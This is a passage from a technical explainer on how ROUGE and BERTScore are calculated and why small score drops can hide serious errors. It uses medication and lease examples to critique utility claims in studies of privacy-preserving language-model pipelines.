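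| Last day for notice under a lease | The break date, the notice period, which party may leave | One label for both parties, or labels for the dates | Numbered parties and shifted dates |
| Whether a clause is enforceable | The governing law | Another state as a surrogate | Keep the state and replace the parties' names |
| Advice on an asylum claim | Nationality, dates of travel, family ties | A label for the nationality | Keep nationality and family ties; replace names and case numbers |

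Shifting dates can also introduce errors. If the law changed between the real date and the shifted one, the model may apply the wrong version. A notice period that ended on a public holiday may also end on a working day after the shift.

Keeping the details in the last column also reduces privacy. A nationality, a family of six and a month of arrival may be enough for someone who knows the community to recognise an asylum seeker. When the task needs the same details that would identify the person, changing the labels cannot both preserve performance and protect privacy. The firm then has to run the model itself or find a provider it can lawfully trust with the unaltered record.

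## How ROUGE and BERTScore are calculated

ROUGE and BERTScore each give a number for how similar a model's answer is to a reference text, which is often a summary that a person wrote. Software can't check a discharge summary by looking for an exact match, because two doctors who agree about a patient may write letters with few phrases in common. A doctor could judge the letters, but a test of several pipelines at several settings may produce thousands, so the two scores serve as a substitute.

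Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to evaluate automatic summaries, and researchers now also use it for question answering and image captions. ROUGE counts the words that two texts share, so it penalises an answer that is right but worded differently.

BERTScore was an attempt to fix this. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Older word-counting scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning, because the first shares more words with the reference. ROUGE-1, the simplest ROUGE score, also ranks them this way, at 0.44 and 0.25. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 machine translation and image captioning systems, not on medical or legal summaries. On one ordinary graphics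 card, they scored about 190 pairs of sentences a second.

### How ROUGE counts shared words

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. For either one,

precision = shared items ÷ items in the answer

recall = shared items ÷ items in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If an item is repeated, the number of times it counts as shared is the smaller of its counts in the two texts, so a model can't raise its score by repeating "warfarin" more often than the reference does. Low recall means the answer lacks words from the reference, and low precision means it contains words that aren't in the reference. F1 is high only if both are high.

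ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. The formulas are the same, except that the length of this series replaces the number of shared items.

Suppose the reference text is "Start warfarin 5 mg daily and stop aspirin", which has eight words and seven pairs of adjacent words. One model writes "Start aspirin 5 mg daily and stop warfarin", which swaps the drugs, so the patient would stop the one she needs. Another writes "Begin warfarin 5 mg once a day, discontinue aspirin", which is correct.

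| Score | Drugs swapped | Safe paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 8 shared words; precision 8/8, recall 8/8, F1 1.00 | 4 shared words; precision 4/9, recall 4/8, F1 0.47 |
| ROUGE-2 | 4 shared pairs; precision 4/7, recall 4/7, F1 0.57 | 2 shared pairs; precision 2/8, recall 2/7, F1 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 6 words in order; precision 6/8, recall 6/8, F1 0.75 | 4 words in order; precision 4/9, recall 4/8, F1 0.47 |

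The dangerous answer scores highest on all three measures. Its ROUGE-1 is perfect because it uses exactly the same words as the reference, and ROUGE-1 ignores word order. The swap lowers its ROUGE-2 by removing "start warfarin", "warfarin 5" and "stop aspirin", but "5 mg", "mg daily", "daily and" and "and stop" still match. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is "start 5 mg daily and stop", which omits both drugs. The paraphrase shares only "warfarin", "5", "mg" and "aspirin" with the reference. It gets no credit for "begin", "discontinue" or "once a day", although they mean the same as "start", "stop" and "daily".

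Leaving out one word can do as much harm as swapping two. If an answer drops "not" from the lease term "The tenant may not terminate before 1 March 2027", a client who relies on it might serve notice years too early. All eight words of the answer appear in the nine-word reference, so precision is 8/8, recall is 8/9 and ROUGE-1 is 0.94. ROUGE-L is also 0.94, because the eight words are in the right order. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.80.

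The penalty also shrinks as the text grows. If the same word is missing from a summary that otherwise matches a 400-word reference exactly, ROUGE-1 is 0.999. ROUGE weights every word equally, so omitting "not" lowers the score as much as omitting "the".

### Settings that change a ROUGE score

Before counting matches, the software has to split the text into words. By default, TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, a widely used implementation, replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space, so "0.5 mg" becomes three words, "0", "5" and "mg". Suppose the reference is "Take warfarin 0.5 mg daily" and the answer is "Take warfarin 5 mg daily", which is ten times the dose. The answer lacks only the "0", so ROUGE-1 is 0.91. If the software splits the text only at spaces, "0.5" and "5" are different words and the score is 0.80, but "aspirin" followed by a comma no longer matches "aspirin"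 without one.

The same default turns the numbered placeholders [PERSON-1] and [PERSON-2] into "person 1" and "person 2". An answer that names the wrong person therefore still gets half the credit for the label if the software scores it before restoring the real names.

In languages written without spaces, a separate program has to split the text into words. In *MEDRECT*, a test of how well models correct errors in clinical texts, Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa (2025) used MeCab for Japanese and split the English at spaces. *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization* criticises researchers who apply ROUGE and BERTScore to many languages without accounting for such differences.

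Stemming cuts off word endings, so "stopped" counts as "stop". If the reference is "Stop aspirin" and the answer is "Aspirin stopped", ROUGE-1 is 0.50 without stemming and 1.00 with it. The ROUGE software on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, leaves stemming off by default.

For longer texts, the ROUGE-L score also depends on whether the software splits them into sentences. Google's package, described in PyPI's *ROUGE score*, offers two versions. One treats the whole text as a single series of words. The other compares each reference sentence with all the sentences of the answer, so sentence order matters much less. If the reference is "Stop aspirin. Start warfarin." and the answer gives the same two sentences in reverse order, the first version gives 0.50 and the second 1.00. By default, the package recognises a new sentence only by a line break, so a model that writes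 its answer as one paragraph can score lower than one that writes a list.

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) measures how much these choices matter by repeatedly scoring a simple method while changing one setting at a time. The method summarises a news article by copying its first three sentences. The table gives the change in score, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row shows the average difference between the five leading summarisation models on the same articles.

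| Change in the scoring | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn stemming on | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Ignore very common words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Do not split the text into sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Average gap between leading models | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Turning on stemming raises ROUGE-1 by about three times the typical gap between leading models. A team that uses stemming could therefore publish a higher score than a team that doesn't, even if its model is no better.

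Readers usually can't tell which settings a team used. Of the 2,834 papers reporting ROUGE scores that Grusky reviewed, only 5% listed the settings and only 35% named the software. He also compared 17 ROUGE packages with Lin's original program, and all but one produced some wrong scores. Google's package matched the original on ROUGE-1 with stemming off, but differed on 14% of the summaries with stemming on. Its ordinary ROUGE-L differed on 97% of them. Most of these differences may be small, since Grusky counted any mismatch as an error. But he raised the copying method's ROUGE-1 from 40.34 to 73.89 by combining a faulty package with well-chosen settings, while the best real model scored 47.78.

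Some software, such as TorchMetrics, accepts several reference texts for each answer and by default keeps the score against the closest one. If a second doctor had written "Begin warfarin 5 mg once a day, discontinue aspirin" as another reference, the safe paraphrase's score would rise from 0.47 to 1.00. The swapped answer would still have a ROUGE-1 of 1.00 against the first reference, so more references help correct answers score higher without necessarily making wrong ones easier to detect.

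### How BERTScore matches words

BERTScore measures how similar two words are, rather than only whether they are the same. It uses an encoder, a language model that turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 of them for the encoder that BERTScore uses on English text). These vectors are contextual, meaning that they depend on the surrounding words, so "discharge" gets one vector in "discharge from hospital" and another in "discharge from the wound".

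The software compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them,

cosine similarity = (x · y) ÷ (length of x × length of y),

where x · y is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The full calculation has five steps.

1. The software splits the answer and the reference into tokens, and the encoder produces a vector for each token.
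2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the answer and every token in the reference.
3. For each token in the answer, it keeps the highest similarity to any reference token. The average of these is the precision.
4. For each token in the reference, it keeps the highest similarity to any answer token. The average of these is the recall.
5. It combines the two into F1 with the same formula as ROUGE.

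Researchers call this greedy matching because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that finds the best overall pairing, but it was not consistently better.

In a toy example with invented similarities, the reference is "warfarin 5 mg" and the answer is "aspirin 5 mg". The two drug names have a similarity of 0.80, and the other words match perfectly. Precision and recall are both (0.80 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.93, so F1 is also 0.93. The drug names would have a high similarity because the encoder learned its vectors by predicting hidden words from their context, and doctors write about the two drugs in similar sentences.

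When the answer drops "not" from the lease term, every remaining word has a match in the reference, so BERTScore precision is close to 1. For recall, "not" has no exact match in the answer, so it is matched to the most similar word there. If that similarity is 0.80, recall is (8 + 0.80) ÷ 9 = 0.98 and F1 is 0.99. ROUGE gives the missing word no credit, but BERTScore gives it most of the credit because, in practice, even unrelated words have fairly similar vectors.

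Greedy matching also hides the swapped drugs. In "Start aspirin 5 mg daily and stop warfarin", "warfarin" matches "warfarin" in the reference, and "aspirin" matches "aspirin". If each word had one fixed vector, the score would be exactly 1.00. It can fall below that only because neighbouring words influence each vector, so the result depends on how much the vector for "warfarin" changes when the word follows "stop".

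Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of error with sentence pairs in which swapped words often change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The result was 54% for ROUGE-L and 69% for BERTScore, so context helps, but BERTScore still scored the false paraphrase higher almost a third of the time. On ordinary question pairs, the results were 74% for ROUGE-L and 76% for BERTScore.

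The researchers also found that BERTScore has trouble with factual errors. They ranked 560 translations from German by their similarity to a reference. One translation referred to a lack of knowledge of English where the reference had German. People ranked it 558th, almost the worst, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another gave a man's height as about 1.80 metres where the reference had "about 5ft 11in tall". People ranked it 124th, but BERTScore ranked it 551st because it did not treat the two heights as equal. A summary that converts units, or writes "six months" as "half a year", could lose credit in the same way.

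BERTScore still improves on word counting for its intended purpose. On German-to-English translations, it agreed with people about which of two translations was better in about 78% of cases, compared with 71% for BLEU, the standard word-counting score for translation. Both percentages follow from the published rank correlations (0.550 and 0.415).

### Rescaling

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues paired a million English sentences at random, and did the same for other languages and encoders. The average score of such unrelated pairs is the baseline b, and the rescaled score is

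(score − b) ÷ (1 − b).

In the toy case with a baseline of 0.80, the raw score of 0.933 for the wrong drug becomes (0.933 − 0.80) ÷ 0.20 = 0.67. Rescaling doesn't change how answers rank, but it makes a score that looked excellent look poor.

The real baseline for English is close to the invented one. The PyPI page for the official software, *BERTScore*, gives a raw score of 0.959 and a rescaled score of 0.759 for the same set of sentences, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Two unrelated sentences therefore score 0.83 on average with the default English encoder, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the meaning survived. Rescaling is off by default in both the official package and the Hugging Face version.

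Rescaling also multiplies every difference. With a baseline of 0.83, a raw loss of 0.01 becomes a rescaled loss of about 0.06.

### Encoder, layer and word pieces

BERTScore is a family of scores, one for each encoder. The official package uses RoBERTa-large for English, a multilingual encoder for most other languages, and SciBERT, trained on scientific papers, if the user selects scientific English. The package's documentation recommends DeBERTa, a newer encoder, because its scores follow human ratings of translations more closely, but RoBERTa-large remains the default. Another package, modern-bert-score, uses ModernBERT by default (*Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*).

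An encoder works in layers, each of which refines the vectors from the one before, and BERTScore uses the vectors from a single layer. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores best matched human judgements of machine translations from 2016, which was layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of 12 for the smaller version of BERT. Agreement with the human judgements dropped sharply in the final layers. The choice did not take documents such as discharge summaries or leases into account.

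A hospital can load an encoder trained on clinical notes, but it then has to choose a layer and calculate a baseline itself. If modern-bert-score has no baseline for an encoder and the user does not supply one, it will not rescale the scores. A clinical encoder should handle abbreviations and drug names better than a general one. It may not distinguish warfarin from aspirin any better, because clinical notes also use the two names in similar sentences. A tester can check this by scoring a few dozen answers with deliberate errors before trusting the scores.

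The encoder also determines how unfamiliar words split into tokens, and each token counts separately in the average. An uncommon drug name that splits into four tokens has four times the weight of "not". A label such as [PERSON-1] may split into about six tokens, including the brackets and the hyphen. If the answer has [PERSON-2] instead, only one of those tokens is wrong.

BERTScore results can also depend on software versions and text formatting. According to the documentation, the fast version of the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens, gives different scores from the standard one, and updating a supporting library may change the results. With RoBERTa, even double spaces between words add tokens.

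### Word weighting and long documents

Ordinary BERTScore gives every token the same weight. An optional setting gives more weight to tokens that appear in few of the reference texts. This inverse document frequency, or idf, is

idf(w) = −log(share of reference texts that contain w),

with a small adjustment for words that appear in none of them. In the adjusted version, a word that appears in c of M reference texts has a weight of log((M + 1) ÷ (c + 1)).

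Suppose that, out of 100 reference summaries, 4 contain "warfarin", 60 contain "5" and 90 contain "mg". The weights are then about 3.01, 0.50 and 0.10. When the answer has "aspirin 5 mg" instead of "warfarin 5 mg", weighted recall is

(3.01 × 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.10) ÷ (3.01 + 0.50 + 0.10) = 0.83,

compared with 0.93 without weights. Weighting thus makes the wrong drug more visible. For the lease it does the opposite. Nearly every lease summary contains "not", so its weight is close to zero and leaving it out costs almost nothing.

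Zhang and colleagues found that weighting helped a little on some translation tests and not at all on others, and they left it out of their later translation experiments. The weights are also unreliable when there are few reference texts, as with a hospital that has 30 summaries by its own doctors. With a single reference, every word in it has a weight of zero.

RoBERTa and BERT can process at most 510 tokens of text, or roughly 350 to 400 words of English, and the official BERTScore package cuts off anything beyond that. A two-page lease summary is longer than this, and many discharge summaries put the instructions on medicines and follow-up near the end. Two answers that are identical up to the cutoff get the same score, even if one then tells the patient to keep taking warfarin and the other tells her to stop. ModernBERT can process about 8,000 tokens, which is enough for most summaries.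 A tester can also score the text section by section if the answer and the reference have matching sections.

The choice between precision, recall and F1 also affects how closely BERTScore matches human ratings. On image captions, its recall had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings of the systems, compared with 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. On shortened texts, recall correlated best with people's ratings of preserved meaning (0.64, against 0.36 for precision), and precision correlated best with their ratings of grammar (0.47, against 0.29 for recall). Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 because it was the most dependable for translation. For a discharge summary, where the main worry may be a missing instruction, recall is worth reporting separately.

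### Comparing scores from two studies

Raw and rescaled BERTScores can make the same result look different. With RoBERTa-large and its baseline of 0.83, for example, a fall in the raw score from 0.96 to 0.94 is equivalent to a fall in the rescaled score from 0.76 to 0.64. If one study of redaction reported the raw scores and another reported the rescaled ones, the second method would seem to do six times as much damage.

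Raw BERTScores from different encoders are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues gave a German-to-English translation system a raw score of 0.943 and an English-to-German system 0.867. After rescaling, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.664 and 0.656, because the encoder for German has a much lower baseline, of about 0.61. Rescaling corrects for the different baselines, but encoders can still differ in which errors lower the score most.

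Studies also differ in how they treat missing answers. Iwase and colleagues gave a score of zero whenever a model failed to notice that a clinical text contained an error. If a model overlooks two errors out of ten and its eight corrections average 0.95, its score is 0.76 under their rule, but 0.95 if only the eight corrections are scored. They chose the rule so that a model could not do well by correcting only the easy cases. To compare their results with those of doctors in an earlier competition, they had to switch to that competition's scoring method.

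They also state that they compute BERTScore without rescaling and use a multilingual DeBERTa encoder so that the same encoder handles both English and Japanese. They warn against comparing scores between the two languages directly, because the texts come from different exams and contain different kinds of error. GPT-5's lower BERTScore on the Japanese texts (0.712, compared with 0.848 on the English texts) therefore does not show that it is worse at correcting Japanese.

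Scores also depend on who wrote the reference text. If the references are short and telegraphic, a model that writes full sentences will get low precision, however good its content is. Replacing one person's references with another's can change which model scores higher.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems if the same software scores every method against the same references with the same settings. The official BERTScore package prints a code with each result to record the encoder, the layer, the word weighting, the software versions and whether it rescaled the scores. A law firm choosing between two published methods would have to run both on the same files and score the answers itself.

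## From a similarity score to a claim that usefulness was kept

A firm that tests two privacy methods on the same files with the same scoring software still has to decide which texts to compare. Researchers report three different comparisons as "utility", and a high score means something different in each.

| Comparison | Texts compared | What a high score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
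| Input comparison | The altered record and the original record | The alteration changed little of the text | Whether the model's answer changed |
| Answer comparison | The answer from the altered record and the answer from the original | The alteration changed little of the answer | Whether either answer is right |
| Reference comparison | Each answer and a text by an expert | The answer resembles what the expert wrote | Whether the differences matter, and whether the expert left anything out |

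Suppose a model leaves the instruction to stop warfarin out of Ruth Lindqvist's discharge summary, whether it reads the original notes or the altered ones. An input comparison cannot detect the omission because it does not use the summary. An answer comparison gives a high score because both summaries lack the instruction. A reference comparison can detect the omission if the doctor's summary includes the instruction, but one missing sentence lowers the score by only a few points.

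### Altered text against original text

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program on the user's computer that replaces real details in a question with surrogates and restores them in the reply. Claude Sonnet wrote the 1,124 test questions around fabricated details, such as a social security number in a request for help with a tax return.

Jathanna scored each altered question against the original with BERTScore. Surrogates averaged 94.85%, while the default labels from Microsoft's Presidio, such as [PERSON], averaged 81.59%. The scores varied by only a few points from question to question, so the gap is not due to chance. But Presidio's labels are not numbered, so the test does not cover placeholders such as [PERSON-1].

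The comparison did not include any answers. Jathanna calls the score "a lower bound on actual utility" and leaves a study of answer quality to future work, but the calculation does not guarantee a lower bound, because a surrogate can keep the score high and still ruin the answer. Suppose someone born in 1950 asks about Medicare, the American insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and the program changes the birth year to 1990. The two questions would have a high BERTScore, but the model may reply that the person is too young.

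SurrogateShield accounts for this problem in one case. When a user asks which pharmacies are open near an address, the program changes only the house number, by two to eight, because an address in another city would produce useless results. A question with the wrong city would probably still have scored well on similarity.

The low score for labels is also hard to interpret. If these are raw scores, 81.59% is slightly below the average of about 83% for two unrelated English sentences with the same encoder. Yet "draft a resignation letter for [PERSON]" is closer in meaning to the original request than a random sentence. The brackets and capital letters of a label make up a large share of the tokens in a short question, which may lower the score.

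In a long record the opposite happens. If a tool changes 3% of the tokens in forty pages of notes, and each changed token has a similarity of 0.8 to its best match, the score is about 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.994, whether the tool changed street names or drug doses.

### The answer from altered text against the answer from the original

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, apply randomised response to each character of a text. With 94 printable characters to choose from and ε = 5.5, the procedure keeps a character about 72% of the time, so a six-letter word stays intact about 14% of the time. The privacy budgets for its six letters add up to 33.

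The provider's model then receives the damaged text and is told to repair and summarise it. The researchers expect a model to repair common words from context, but to have few clues to a rare surname. They tested this on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 Enron emails. To measure usefulness, they turned each summary into a single vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the summaries of the damaged and original texts.

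With GPT-4o mini and ε = 5.5, the model restored 70% of the ordinary words in the medical records and 18% of the sensitive ones, and the summaries were about 80% similar. The researchers recommend this setting. At ε = 6.5, the model restored 89% of the ordinary words but also 64% of the sensitive ones. A word counts as restored only if it matches the original exactly, so a name restored as "Stephenson" instead of "Stevenson" counts as protected.

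Interpreting the 80% requires two other figures, and the researchers report neither. One is the similarity of two summaries that the model writes from the same original on separate runs. If that were 82%, the alteration would have had almost no effect. The other is the similarity of summaries of two different patients. If summaries of two patients with heart failure were 70% similar, 80% would be a poor result.

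The similarity score can miss a wrong dose. At ε = 5.5, the "5" in "warfarin 5 mg" survives 72% of the time and becomes a different digit 2.7% of the time. Otherwise it becomes a letter or symbol, and the model has to guess the dose or leave it out. Records with 20 single-digit doses each would average about one wrong but normal-looking dose for every two records. The rest of the summary would be unaffected, so its vector would hardly change.

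Comparing answers is still more informative than comparing inputs, because it covers how the model handles the altered text and any restoration afterwards. A hospital can also do it on its own files without asking a doctor to write anything. But the score measures difference, so it falls even when the difference is an improvement, such as when the summary from the altered notes mentions an allergy that the other summary missed.

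### Answers against an expert's text

Hughes, Aletras and Ma (2025), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, compared summaries by six language models with reference summaries from hospitals and refugee cases. The hospital records, from MIMIC-IV, and the refugee cases were already anonymous, so the researchers used GPT-4o to add invented names, ages, dates and places to the documents. They left the reference summaries anonymous.

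The models were DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4o, two Llama models and two Qwen models. The researchers tried six ways of prompting them:

- asking for a summary with no mention of privacy
- telling the model not to reveal names, ages, dates, places or gender
- adding example summaries to that instruction
- having the model anonymise the document first and then summarise it
- having it summarise first and then anonymise the summary
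- having it first answer questions about which personal details the document contains

They also fine-tuned the Llama and Qwen models on pairs of documents and anonymous summaries. They used GPT-4o to search the finished summaries for leaks. The table gives ROUGE-1 and BERTScore on a scale of 0 to 100, and the share of summaries with at least one leaked detail.

| Model and method | Medical ROUGE-1 | Medical BERTScore | Medical summaries with a leak | Legal ROUGE-1 | Legal BERTScore | Legal summaries with a leak |
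|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat, plain request | 24.0 | 80.4 | 99.6% | 6.1 | 74.2 | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, told to protect privacy | 26.1 | 81.4 | 47.4% | 7.0 | 76.8 | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, summary then anonymised | 25.7 | 81.9 | 71.6% | 9.3 | 76.7 | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 27.1 | 81.4 | 99.9% | 7.0 | 77.0 | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to protect privacy | 26.3 | 81.2 | 71.5% | 7.6 | 78.0 | 86.2% |
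| GPT-4o, summary then anonymised | 25.6 | 80.9 | 74.9% | 8.1 | 77.5 | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain request | 27.7 | 81.1 | 89.3% | 5.7 | 75.9 | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summary then anonymised | 14.4 | 77.5 | 87.2% | 9.3 | 76.9 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned and told to protect privacy | 25.7 | 83.3 | 99.2% | 24.5 | 80.0 | 0.7% |

Almost every medical summary leaked something when the prompt did not mention privacy. Asking for privacy greatly reduced DeepSeek-Chat's leaks on hospital records but hardly reduced GPT-4o's on refugee cases. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated leaks from the legal summaries but not from the medical ones. *Investigating Privacy Preservation of Language Models in Legal Text Summarization* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2026), a later preliminary study of legal text alone, again found that models often cannot keep identifiers out of summaries.

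The leak counts are strict because they include any age and any pronoun that reveals gender. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent with each other, so small differences between rows deserve little weight.

DeepSeek-Chat's similarity scores rose when it had to protect privacy, probably because the reference summaries were also anonymous, so a summary without names looks more like them. A family doctor would not necessarily find such a summary more useful.

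Most of these methods also don't hide the record from the provider. The exception is a variant in which Presidio redacted the document first. With redaction, the medical BERTScore fell for all six models compared with a plain request, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The effect looked quite different under ROUGE-1, which fell by half for Llama 3.1 8B, from 27.7 to 14.2, but rose slightly for the smaller Qwen model, from 21.2 to 22.9.

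Hughes and colleagues also recruited two doctors to write private summaries of 74 of the hospital records. The doctors leaked almost nothing except gender, which they revealed through pronouns about 4% of the time. Their summaries scored a ROUGE-1 of 34.0 and a BERTScore of 82.4 against the references. DeepSeek-Chat scored 25.7 and 81.9 when it anonymised its summaries after writing them. The models' figures are identical to those for the full medical test set, so the doctors and the models were probably not scored on the same records.

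Finally, Hughes and colleagues had three native English speakers, not recruited for medical or legal expertise, judge 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote which. Two annotated every pair and the third settled disagreements. They preferred the fine-tuned Llama 70B in 47 pairs and DeepSeek-Chat in 43, and liked both in the other ten. Hughes and colleagues take this as a preference for the fine-tuned model, but tossing a coin for each of the 90 decided pairs would produce a gap of four or more about three quarters of the time.

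The readers found leaked source details in none of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries and five of Llama's. GPT-4o's automatic search had flagged between 47% and 88% of DeepSeek-Chat's medical summaries, even with the prompts meant to protect privacy. The preference question did not cover correctness, which a reader without medical training would have had difficulty judging.

### The argument from a small fall in the score

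In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) draws the usual conclusion from these comparisons. He fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conversations between doctors and patients, and added noise during training so that no single conversation could influence the model much. This protects the people whose conversations trained the model, but it does not hide what a patient later types into it.

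Bhujel compared the models' replies to 5,000 patients with physicians' replies. He reported ROUGE-L, BERTScore and entity F1. Entity F1 measures how many medical terms, such as drugs and conditions, appear in both replies in exactly the same form. The best model fine-tuned with noise did not differ significantly from the model fine-tuned without it on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. He concluded that the method "preserves core aspects of medical dialogue quality".

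The last two columns of the table come from a separate test, PubMedQA, which has 500 questions about biomedical research, each answered yes, no or maybe.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Entity F1 | PubMedQA accuracy | Accuracy when the right answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.133 | 0.830 | 0.112 | 0.554 | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 0.163 | 0.829 | 0.096 | 0.642 | 0.526 |
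| Fine-tuned with noise, ε = 7 | 0.154 | 0.833 | 0.094 | 0.550 | 0.058 |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 7 | 0.156 | 0.836 | 0.103 | 0.546 | 0.046 |
| Deliberately overtrained, without noise | 0.162 | 0.823 | 0.093 | 0.536 | 0.699 |

PrivMedChat, which adds a stage of training on preferred replies, has a better BERTScore than the model without noise but did much worse on the questions. It answered "yes" to nearly all of them and did no better than a program that always says yes. PrivMedChat also scored higher on entity F1, the measure meant to catch clinical content, and the model without any fine-tuning scored highest of all.

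Three judge models rated PrivMedChat's replies higher overall than those of the model trained without noise (2.86 against 2.40), so its conversational replies may be better. But answering a patient is a different task from weighing up a research finding, and a clinic that wanted the model for work like the second would have learned nothing from the BERTScores.

The step from "the score barely fell" to "usefulness was kept" depends on four premises:

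1. The reference is a good answer.
2. Similarity to the reference tracks quality.
3. A small difference in the score means a small loss of quality.
4. The average stands for the cases that matter.

If any of them fails, the conclusion can be false even when every score is correct.

### Whether the reference is a good answer

In an input comparison, the reference is the original question or record, which is not an answer. In an answer comparison, the reference is the model's answer to the original text, so a pipeline that reproduces the model's mistakes scores better than one that corrects them.

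An expert's text is a better standard, but the experts usually wrote it for another purpose. The reference summaries of refugee cases averaged 20 words. If a model writes 300 words that include every word of a 20-word reference, its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 20 ÷ (300 + 20) = 0.125, or 12.5 out of 100, so a thorough summary cannot score well. When Llama 3.1 8B had to protect privacy, fine-tuning raised its ROUGE-1 on legal documents from about 5 to 24.5. Part of that gain may come from learning to write short summaries, which also have less room for leaks.

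The hospital references were much longer, 375 words on average, but the doctors' summaries still reached only 34 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. The score does not distinguish between choosing different facts from the reference and wording the same facts differently. Bhujel's physician replies pose a similar problem. An entity F1 of about 0.1 means that hardly any of a model's medical terms match the physician's exactly. A reply that says "heart attack" gets no credit if the physician wrote "myocardial infarction". Two physicians could also reasonably ask the same patient about different things.

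Hospitals can test this premise by having a second competent doctor summarize some of the same records and scoring those summaries against the first doctor's. If the second doctor scores 34, a model's score of 26 is much closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

### Whether similarity tracks quality

The evidence that BERTScore agrees with human judgments comes mostly from machine translation, where the reference and the answer have to express the same content. The evidence is weaker for summaries, which can differ in what they include. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, deleting whole sections from a brief, starting with the one on policy implications, barely changed its BERTScore. ROUGE dropped sharply when only the grammar or wording changed. The benchmark relies on a judge model for these tasks instead.

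Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that agreement with people's ratings is not enough, and they propose two further tests. A score should fall when somebody removes or corrupts relevant information, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing a verdict while keeping the vocabulary. It should not rise when somebody adds filler or makes a claim vaguer.

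Across peer reviews, summaries and question answering, judge models agreed best with human ratings but were open to this kind of manipulation. This matters because privacy methods often change a text in the same ways. Generalisation makes claims vaguer, and redaction removes information. A hospital that tests a score on deliberate errors should therefore include summaries with the whole medication section deleted.

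The medical results of Hughes and colleagues suggest that BERTScore might not fall by much. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored higher (83.3) than the two doctors (82.4), although they were probably scored on different records. If these are raw scores from the default English encoder, both are close to the average for two unrelated sentences, and the legal scores of DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o are well below that average.

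### Whether a small difference means a small loss

A two-point difference in BERTScore can be large or trivial, depending on how widely the scores spread in a particular test. All twelve of Bhujel's models scored between 0.823 and 0.839, including one he deliberately overtrained by running through the training data 20 times. That model scored only 0.006 lower on BERTScore and 0.001 lower on ROUGE-L than the normally trained model. But its accuracy on PubMedQA was almost 11 points lower, and its perplexity, which measures how improbable the physicians' actual replies are under the model, was ten times higher.

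In *VAGUE-Gate*, Hemmat, Moqadas and colleagues (2025) measured ROUGE-L and faithfulness, an automatic estimate of how well the passages support the answer, while making a privacy setting stricter. Their program rewrites passages from customer service, healthcare and legal documents in vaguer terms before a model uses them to answer questions. The setting, ε, runs from 1.0 down to 0.1, but at 1.0 the program may keep every detail, so ε works more as a control on vagueness than as a true privacy budget.

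| Model | ROUGE-L, ε = 1.0 | ROUGE-L, ε = 0.1 | Faithfulness, ε = 1.0 | Faithfulness, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.301 | 0.275 | 0.747 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.817 | 0.586 |

With GPT-4o mini, ROUGE-L fell by 0.026 and faithfulness fell by 0.176, nearly seven times as much. With Llama, faithfulness fell about three times as much as ROUGE-L. Because the ratio differs between models, a hospital could not estimate the loss in faithfulness from the loss in ROUGE-L without measuring both for its own model, and once it had measured faithfulness directly, it would not need the ROUGE score. These ratios are rough because the faithfulness scores are a model's estimates.

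A statistical test does not show whether usefulness was kept, either. Bhujel found no significant difference, which means that the test could not distinguish the two models' average scores. The models still differed clearly on questions with the answer "no". Jathanna's 13-point gap is too consistent to be due to chance, but nobody knows how many answers became less useful as a result.

### Whether the average stands for the cases that matter

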